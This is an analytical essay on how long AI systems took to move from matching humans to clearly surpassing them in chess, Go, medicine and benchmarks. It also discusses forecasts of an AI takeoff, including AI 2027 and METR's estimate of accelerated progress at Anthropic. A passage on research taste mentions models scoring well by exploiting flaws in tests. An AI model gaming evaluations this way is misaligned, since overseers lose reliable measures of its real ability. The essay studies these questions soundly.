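| Go | 2016 | 2017 | about 1 year | closed |
| Distorted images, three types | 2021 | 2025 | about 4 years | closed |
| Proving stated conjectures | summer 2026 | autumn 2026 | 3 to 5 months | closed |
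| City driving, against average drivers | after 2020 | 2023 | at most 3 years | closed |
| Translation, English to German and Spanish | 2024 | – | 2 years so far | open |
| Student programming contests | September 2025 | – | 15 months so far | open |
| Forecasting, team against team | spring 2026 | – | under a year so far | open |
| Olympiad mathematics | July 2026 | – | 5 months so far | open |
| Reducing measurable alignment failures | August 2026 | – | 4 months so far | open |
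| Telephone speech | 2016 | – | 10 years so far | disputed claim |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 2017 | – | 9 years so far | disputed claim |
| Translation, Chinese to English | 2018 | – | 8 years so far | disputed claim |
| Dota 2 and StarCraft II | 2019 | – | unmeasured | developers stopped |
| ImageNet photographs | 2020 | – | unmeasured | no room on the test |

The table omits freelance projects and the whole job of a radiologist because AI has not reached parity at them. With only seven closed intervals and at least nine plausible causes, no statistical method could separate the causes. But comparing pairs of cases can show which explanations are too simple.

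### Feedback and practice

Reliable feedback that is easy to get helps AI reach parity. In 2026, language models matched skilled people at making programs run faster, but did little better than guessing at choosing between research proposals. The models were of roughly the same generation, so hardware and funding cannot explain much of the difference.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed many comparisons of AI with experts. On well-defined tasks with checkable answers, AI repeatedly went from well below the experts to at least their level in one or two years. For example, when GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts about a year later.

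However, good feedback does not guarantee a short interval after parity. Chess has the longest closed interval in the table, even though every game has a clear result. A checkable result does not guarantee parity either. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. It is easy to check whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher, but the robot cannot practise the task a million times overnight.

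Self-play provides that much practice in games. It probably helps explain why Go had a shorter interval than chess, where programmers wrote most of the evaluation rules by hand. Eye screening, which has no equivalent of self-play, improved slowly. According to AI Impacts, a 1996 program caught 88.4% of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy patients. Google's program was the first to match specialists on both measures, in late 2016. AI Impacts describes the gap as about ten years, although the dates it gives are 20 years apart.

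Self-play alone is not enough to make the interval short. Limit hold'em programs learned by playing themselves, but they took about seven years to go from beating professionals to being practically unbeatable.

### Computing power and money

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. In chess, ten times as much computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, and the computing power that programs used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 factors of ten. The time needed to build a lead from hardware alone is then:

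years = lead / (points per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year)

A 400-point lead would take 400 / (242 × 0.14), or about 12 years. To gain it in one year, a developer would need about 45 times as much computing power.

These figures probably overstate hardware's contribution. Chess software improved during the same years, and comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes much of that improvement to hardware. In image recognition, software clearly mattered more than hardware. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that matching AlexNet's 2012 performance on ImageNet later took 44 times less computation, while hardware costs would have fallen only 11-fold over the same period.

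The gain from more hardware also depends on the method. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) estimated that gain at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling for chess programs, but about 300 for human brains. A program that scaled like a brain would need only about 2.5 times as much computing power for a 400-point lead. Grace acknowledges that the brain estimate combines several weak correlations, so it mainly shows how much the interval could vary.

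Spending on computer Go rose suddenly while hardware also improved. By Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate, AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Processors had become about 100 times better, and DeepMind used about 75 times as many. At the rate at which computing power grew in chess, a 75-fold increase would have taken 13 years. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the computing for AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million to $30 million.

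A burst of spending can lengthen the interval if it brings parity forward and then stops. IBM spent heavily on chess but declined a rematch after Deep Blue won, and software for home computers took about nine years to reach a comparable level. DeepMind, by contrast, kept improving AlphaGo after it beat Lee.

AlphaGo combined self-play, neural networks, better hardware and a large budget, so the Go case cannot show how much each contributed. DeepMind might not have spent the money without a method that made good use of it.

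### Does a large budget leave less room for a jump?

Some of the fastest passages may reflect research effort that grew sharply near human level. The argument has four steps:

1. A few researchers with small budgets work on a problem, and their programs improve slowly.
2. The programs become good enough that beating a champion looks possible, which attracts a large company.
3. The company quickly adds people and computing power that the field would otherwise have taken many years to accumulate.
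4. AI passes the best people and keeps going, because nothing about the human level makes the company's extra resources run out there.

If this is right, Go's interval was short mostly because no one had spent much on Go before, and intervals should be longer where investment is already high. A company that spends $10 billion a year on training cannot easily spend 75 times as much, or $750 billion, the next year. Progress would then depend on the existing trend in hardware, software and spending.

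Mathematics in 2026 fits this prediction poorly. Companies were already investing heavily in language models, yet AI went from proving useful results to settling famous conjectures within months. A defender could fairly reply that spending on AI overall was high, but spending on any one conjecture was low until OpenAI assigned 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. But this reply weakens the prediction, because if a company can move its computing power between fields within days, individual fields can still advance suddenly even when total spending on AI grows smoothly.

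The argument seems more reliable for AI as a whole than for any single task. It depends on research effort coming mainly from people and money, which becomes less true as AI does more of the research.

### The human range and the room above it

The width of the human range affects how long AI takes to reach the best people more than how long it then takes to clearly surpass them. Chess and Go both have a huge gap between beginners and champions, but going from parity to clear superhuman performance took about nine years in chess and one year in Go. Grace noted that most of the cases where AI passed quickly through the human range were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic. A reader commented that part of the range comes from training. A champion has talent and years of practice, so the gap between champions and beginners is a poor measure of how much people would differ after the same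 training.

How far apart the top people are in skill may matter more. AI Impacts estimates that on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beyond the best player. If one person is far ahead of everyone else, AI may clearly surpass all the other experts before it matches the best one.

A ceiling on performance can make the interval last indefinitely. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that the program Chinook drew six games in 1994 with Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If top players can usually draw against a perfect program, AI can never become clearly superior in even games. Limit hold'em also has a near-perfect strategy, but that strategy still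 wins chips from players who make mistakes.

Some benchmarks have a maximum score even though performance on the task itself can keep improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest achievable score and their results are too close to tell apart. By this definition, a benchmark can still be informative after models match people if it's possible to score higher than people do. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that models solve the easy questions first, so fewer and fewer questions separate the best systems.

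### Many skills, rare errors and the law

AI takes longer to reach parity at jobs that require many skills. Suppose a job needs ten essential skills and AI catches up with people at one of them each year. It reaches parity at the job in the tenth year, when it has already been ahead at the first skill for nine years. It could then become clearly superior almost at once if its lead at the earlier skills counts fully toward the result, but the interval could be long if the weakest skill still limits the result.

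No case in the table shows which is more common. AI matches skilled people on well-specified programming tasks but not on complete freelance projects, so the delay before parity is real. Grace expected general AI to progress gradually, because different skills would pass the human level at different times. This is plausible if performance is roughly an average of many skills, but less so if one missing skill makes the others useless.

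AI also takes longer to reach parity on tasks where rare errors have serious consequences. Margondai and colleagues describe an analysis by Toby Ord in which an AI agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. In that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about 69 times shorter than those it completes half the time. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they need about 22 months to go from 50% to 99% reliability on the same task.

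Similarly, Waymo's cars have a low injury rate on city streets but have made mistakes at freeway construction zones. Rare situations may not be the only cause, since freeways also have higher speeds and Waymo has less experience on them.

Legal limits explain slow adoption better than they explain slow progress. Few laws restrict machine translation of news, for example, yet nobody has shown that it is clearly better than professional translation. Laws can still make the interval harder to measure. In the United States, a physician must interpret every mammogram, so routine screening there provides no evidence of how well AI would perform alone.

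Driving and medicine both combine many skills, costly errors and strict rules. These fields therefore cannot show which of the three matters most.

### Studies across several fields

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* reviewed the history of AI in poker, image classification, text summarisation, visual art and physical dexterity. It dated several stages and compared the strengths of people and machines:

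| Task | Stage | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | Above average to superhuman | 18 (1997–2015) |
| ImageNet | Average to superhuman | 2 (2015–2017) |
| Text summarisation | Beginner to average | 14 (2005–2019) |
| Visual art | Above average to superhuman | 7 (2014–2021) |
| Dexterity | First attempt to beginner | unknown |

Poker programs do not tire, get upset after losing or become too cautious with money. Other programs have weaknesses that help explain why AI can exceed people on an average score before anyone trusts it to work alone. Image programs can sort huge numbers of pictures but may confuse a man with a statue of one. Summarisation programs wrote fluently by 2019, yet 8% to 30% of their summaries contradicted the original text.

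The durations are less useful than the qualitative comparison, partly because "superhuman" meant unbeatable in poker but half of one person's error rate on ImageNet. In 2020, three years after the study's date for superhuman performance on ImageNet, Shankar and colleagues' trained volunteers still did at least as well as the best models. The art dates also depend on taste, and the study says DALL-E needed human input.

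The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead placed people and models on one scale. It used the "Rosetta Stone" method, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which infers the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models from the models' scores. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The lab added groups of people as if they were models:

| Group | Capability | When the best models passed it |
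|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Experts in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | not yet in the lab's data |
| Top performers | 4.53 | not yet in the lab's data |

On this scale, top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. AI went from the average level to the expert level in about two and a half years. The lab extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The strongest model in its data was GPT-5, so the projection does not account for AI's mathematical results in 2026.

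Most groups had only two to four human scores, and the top level came from two people's results, one on a geography game and one on a set of mathematics problems. The lab also removed 8 of 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people but hard for AI. When it included them, average people ranked above experts, because researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions and experts on science. The dates therefore apply to technical questions with definite answers. They measure progress through the human range, but not how quickly AI surpasses the best people by a wide margin.

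### Missing and unfinished cases

Researchers are more likely to record successes than failures. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a survey in which only 51% of 3,765 language and vision benchmarks had results from at least three dates. Some of the others may test tasks on which AI stalled and researchers lost interest. If so, the fields with good records make progress look faster than it usually is.

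Intervals that are still open cause a different problem, because nobody knows how long they will last. The next table shows the effect using the five open intervals and six of the closed ones. It leaves out city driving, where the comparison is with average drivers, and counts the interval as four months for conjectures and two years for no-limit hold'em.

| Treatment of the open intervals | Median |
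|---|---|
| Pretend they end today | about 15 months |
| Leave them out | 3 years |
| Use their lengths so far as minimums | about 4 years |
| Assume they all outlast chess | 9 years |

The four-year estimate uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each length where an interval ended, it takes the share of the intervals known to have lasted that long that continued. For example, five intervals lasted at least two years, and one of the five ended at that point, so the share is 4/5. Multiplying the shares gives the proportion that last more than four years:

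10/11 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 42%

62% of the intervals last more than two years, and the median is four years. If the three disputed claims count as open intervals, the median rises to seven years. The method assumes that the open intervals are otherwise like the closed ones, which is doubtful with so few and such varied cases.

The choice of threshold can matter even more. Reasonable definitions give anything from zero to 26 years for chess, and the definitions in the main table are not equally strict. The interval for limit hold'em ends with a practically unbeatable program, while the interval for distorted images ends with a model far ahead of 19 students. Because the thresholds differ this much, the median is only a rough description of the record.

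### Have intervals become shorter?

The closed intervals that began before 2010 lasted seven and nine years, while most of the later ones lasted two years or less. Part of this difference arises because any long intervals that began recently are still open. An interval that began in 2026, for example, can be closed by now only if it lasted less than a year.

Most early cases were games, while many recent ones are intellectual tasks for general-purpose models. The benchmarks used to track general progress also change. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found this for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Once most models score about the same on a benchmark, researchers need another one to tell them apart, which makes it hard to compare progress across years.

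Comparing similar tasks gives better evidence. The interval was shorter for Go than for chess, and shorter for no-limit hold'em than for limit hold'em, even though the later game in each pair was more complex. Developers had far more computing power by then. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

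Two pairs of games are not much evidence, and the limit hold'em interval was measured to a stricter endpoint. But METR's results suggest that progress on checkable software tasks has also accelerated. At the recent doubling rate, a tenfold increase in AI's time horizon would take about 12 months, compared with 23 months at the original rate. There is no comparable evidence of acceleration on tasks that only human judges can score.

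## What the intervals imply for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed depends on how fast AI improves once it can do the work of AI researchers. AI has not reached that point, so forecasters have looked at how it passed through the range of human ability in other fields, at first mainly in games. More recent forecasts also estimate how much AI will speed up its own development.

### A day or several decades

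Yudkowsky argued that forecasters are wrong to expect AI to pass mice, chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein at roughly even intervals, because he considers the human range so narrow. In an example from Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, even if AI took a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee, it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

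Grace had replied in 2015 that games showed the opposite. Programs took about four decades to go from beginner to champion in chess and about two in backgammon, and progress in translation and driving also looked gradual. She concluded that general AI would take some time to go from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. But she also gave reasons general AI might be faster. Progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from better hardware, while general AI might advance through better algorithms or more training data. Methods that resemble human thought might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do.

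Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, partly because Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating Lee Sedol within six months. Grace's evidence changed his mind, and he looked for reasons the human range might be so wide.

One possibility is that people play chess very inefficiently. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful computer that a child's parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft, so the child builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, yet driverless cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best drivers. Another possibility is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, though Alexander found it surprising that the average would so often fall within the human range.

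Alexander thought the best explanation was that people really do differ enormously. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. Brain volume is a weak guide to intelligence, but by this measure the range among people is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. If people differ this much in intelligence, AI would cross the human range slowly. But evolution produced human intelligence quickly, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. If so, AI could approach the level of the best people slowly and then clearly surpass them soon after reaching it.

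Go roughly followed that pattern, with 30 years in the human range and one year from parity to clear superiority. Language models took about two and a half years to go from the level of average people to that of experts on technical questions with definite answers. That is much faster than programs crossed the human range in chess, but far slower than Yudkowsky argued was possible.

### What researchers expected in 2012 and 2013

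*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked four groups how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. It defined human-level AI as a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligence as one that greatly surpasses every person in most professions. The table gives the median probabilities.

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
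|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Participants in the conferences on general AI raised the overall figure for 30 years considerably, because they gave 42% of the responses and were the most optimistic about progress. The most-cited authors put the 30-year chance at 50%.

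The question also covers more than the parity interval, because it starts at the level of a typical worker and ends beyond the best one. Someone who expected AI to take 20 years to go from the typical worker's level to the best worker's, and then one year to far surpass everyone, would have given the same answers as someone who expected 21 years of steady progress.

### People as a unit of measurement

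Some later forecasts use the differences in skill between people to estimate how far AI might surpass them. These forecasts measure skill in standard deviations (SDs) above the middle of a profession. If skill follows a normal distribution, someone 1 SD above the middle is better than 84% of the profession, and the best of two million people is about 5 SDs above it.

Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the company's few best researchers. AI then takes over the research and makes five years of progress, at the old pace, in a single year. The calculation has three steps:

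1. Five years of progress is 5 / 2 = 2.5 times the gap between the median employee and the best.
2. If the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the middle of the wider field and the best are 4.5 SDs above it, each gap is 3 SDs.
3. AI therefore gains 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 SDs and ends up 12 SDs above the middle, about 7 SDs beyond the best of two million people.

It is easy to count the same acceleration twice here. If AI was already helping with research during the first two years, those years may have contained three years of progress at the old pace. Five more years of progress at the old pace would then cover only 5 / 3 of the gap, or 5 SDs.

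Another approach uses effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted upward for better algorithms. GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 SD higher than its predecessor in competitive programming, probably with about ten times as much computing power. Both comparisons suggest a gain of roughly 1 SD for each tenfold increase, though with a wide margin of error. If automated research raised effective compute a millionfold in a year, AI would gain about 6 SDs.

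Progress per year is easier to measure. On a virology test that ranks each score against those of human experts, GPT-4 Turbo was at the 43rd percentile and o3 at the 94th. A trend line through these and four other models rises by 0.9 standard deviations a year. The trend line is based on a June 2023 date for GPT-4 Turbo, but OpenAI released it in November. Correcting the date raises the trend to about 1.1 standard deviations a year.

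Grace's estimate that 1 SD of chess skill is worth about 300 Elo points allows a rough comparison with chess and Go. By that conversion, the best chess programs gained about a sixth of an SD a year around parity, while AlphaGo gained nearly four SDs in the ten months after it beat Lee. The language models' rate of about 1 SD a year lies between the two.

These extrapolations become much less reliable beyond the skill of the best people. Nobody has observed a researcher 7 SDs above the best one, so we don't know how much the extra skill would help. It might help little if the pace of research depended mainly on how long experiments take.

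### How AI 2027 gets from 5 years to 19

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the estimates behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. They first estimate how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI's help or more computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

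One milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human researcher but faster and in many copies. The next is a superintelligent AI researcher. The skill gap between these two milestones is, by definition, twice the gap between automating a company's median researcher and automating its best. The calculation of how long people would need to close it goes as follows:

1. Automating the median researcher takes about 10 years of human research in total. Automating the best one takes 5 more, which brings the total to 15 and multiplies it by 1.5.
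2. Discoveries become harder to make, so each equal gain in skill requires multiplying the total by the same factor.
3. The next gap is twice as large, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice:

15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result is very sensitive to the first step's length of 5 years. If that step took 1 year, the next would take about 2, and if it took 10, the next would take 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

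| Milestone reached | Assumed speed-up of software research | Human research needed for the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – |

Nineteen years of research would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises gradually from the lower pace to the higher, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives about four months for the same research.

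The estimate of 25 starts with hypothetical researchers who work 30 times as fast as people. They would have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work, which reduces the gain to about 7 times. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Copies of one AI would share blind spots, which roughly halves the total, to 26.

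The evidence for these numbers is thin. It includes an informal poll about computing power and a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another breakdown of the speed-up gave a factor of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside as too high. Three outside forecasters expected the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one to take about a year.

The main assumption is that AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case, each doubling of total research makes further research about 16 times as fast. If AI did all the research, any multiple above two would make progress grow faster than exponentially, at least until something else limited it. Below two, research would still speed up, but not faster than exponentially.

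*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario, which both helped create, with actual events. Progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters had little direct evidence about the speed-up from AI until November 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees, METR's staff concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks.

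The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

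METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

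Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half and compute grows as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
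3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help needed to keep up the pace keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's figure. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give about 3 instead of 9.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's result led the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That speed-up is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although benchmark results had been behind it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the team's most aggressive model.

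All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows when several of their methods predict this researcher will arrive.

| Method | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
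| Extrapolating the gain in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Full model, matched to the 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The taste forecast extends the recent rate of improvement in a straight line, without assuming that automation will increase that rate. The full model includes the effect of automation and usually starts from a higher level of taste, typically that of a median researcher in September 2026. Requiring the full model to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May makes its prediction later.

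The starting level is doubtful, because two new models scored near chance on the TASTE test in November. Choosing experiments to improve a model may be easier, since researchers can test many ideas on a small scale. But if AI's taste is still well below a median researcher's, these dates are too early.

AI's rapid advance in mathematics made Patel more confident of fast progress, and Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. Much of AI research, like mathematics, gives quick feedback, since a small experiment can show whether a change improves a model. The comparison is reasonable for improvements that researchers can measure cheaply, but a training run costs far more than checking a proof.

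In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He warns that small changes in an accelerating trend can move the predicted date a lot.

### Judgement that is hard to check

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the AI Futures model by dividing research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether an improvement in a small experiment will carry over to a large training run. AI can practise this because researchers eventually see the result. The other is judging whether a higher score means that the model is really more useful. This is harder to practise, because a model can score well by exploiting flaws in the test, and its real value may become clear only after people use it.

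In the AI Futures model, taste improves by 3 SDs for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first skill but assumes 0.5 SDs for the second. Under these assumptions, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve by 3 SDs.

Making one skill improve at one-sixth the rate therefore delays the milestone by only 20 months. At the slower rate, AI would need six years of progress at the 2025 pace to gain 3 SDs, but the other skills keep speeding up research, so it would make that progress in less than six years. The slower rate of 0.5 SDs a year is an assumption, and a lower one would delay the milestone further. Slow progress in research judgement could postpone or lengthen a takeoff without preventing it.

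### Evidence for a slower takeoff

METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is one reason to doubt that progress has doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

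The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will cause an intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating as AI improves AI. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, which would limit the overall pace. Research could also suffer if researchers all used similar models and their ideas became more alike.

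The software comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on the share of tasks AI can do, but it is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which measures how fast the models improved. However, METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it does not show whether harder-to-measure abilities are also improving faster.

If Naam's criticism of METR's time horizons is right, the forecasts should be later, but takeoff wouldn't necessarily be slower. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, the 33- to 41-fold difference he found puts real work about 18 or 19 months behind, and that delay would grow only if the ratio did.

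In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference and that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan. Their longer-run expectations differ more. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

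### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Some of this disagreement comes from vague milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three by asking what would happen to an industry if it lost all its human workers:

- **Adequacy:** AI can keep the industry going without people, however badly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise without the people.

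Suppose an industry produces 100 units with people and AI together, 40 with only people and 30 with only AI. It has reached adequacy but not parity, because losing the people would reduce output by 70 units and losing the AI would reduce it by 60. It passes parity when AI alone can produce more than 40, and supremacy when AI alone can produce more than 100.

Parity in this sense differs from matching the best people, because AI could reach it while still being worse than people at important parts of the work. Supremacy is close to the point where a human partner no longer improves the result, which chess reached about 20 to 26 years after Deep Blue's win. Cotra also counts the cost of the people, so supremacy could come sooner, because a grandmaster who occasionally improved an engine's move might not be worth a salary.

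Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to producing everything AI runs on, including chips and power plants. In April 2026 she expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and thought parity might take another couple of years. AI that had reached supremacy in research but not in production would still depend on people for its hardware.

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how much progress these fields would make in each calendar year after AI could do all their intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the average pace of the past two decades. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to match humans soon but change the physical world slowly.

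Physical work could greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If half the time in battery research is spent thinking and half building and testing, AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace. To make progress ten times as fast, it would also have to cut building and testing time by four fifths.

### What past intervals can contribute

The method behind *AI 2027* separates how long people would take to improve AI by a given amount from how much AI speeds them up. Past intervals from human parity to clear superhuman performance are evidence only about the first, because people did the research in every case. AlphaGo improved by playing itself, but people designed its network and decided how to train it.

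The table combines several durations with different speed-ups, each assumed to stay constant. The speed-up of 2 is a round figure close to METR's estimate.

| Time at the human pace | 2 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, as in Go | 6 months | about 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 9 years, as in chess | 4½ years | about 2 years | 4 months |
| 19 years, as in *AI 2027* | 9½ years | about 4 years | 9 months |

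The *AI 2027* forecast depends on AI speeding up research by 25 times or more, not on a short historical interval. Its 19-year interval is about twice as long as the one in chess. METR estimates a speed-up of about two times, but this covers training compute as well as software, so the speed-up for software alone may be nearer three. That is still far below 25, though METR measured AI that works with people, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure is for AI that replaces them.

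Assuming a constant speed-up would also understate the effect of AI that keeps improving. Suppose each year's worth of progress makes research 50% faster. The first year's worth would still take a year, but nine years' worth would take about three (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 and so on). Compounding therefore matters most where the interval would otherwise be long. The effect would be weaker if research also became harder.

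Games are also a poor guide to how the many skills in AI research will combine. AI might match the best researchers only when its weakest important skill, perhaps judging open-ended research, catches up. In that case, it could become clearly superhuman soon after reaching parity, even if parity took a long time to arrive. In radiology and driving, most of the delay came before AI reached parity at the whole job, so those fields are better evidence that takeoff could start late than that it would be slow.
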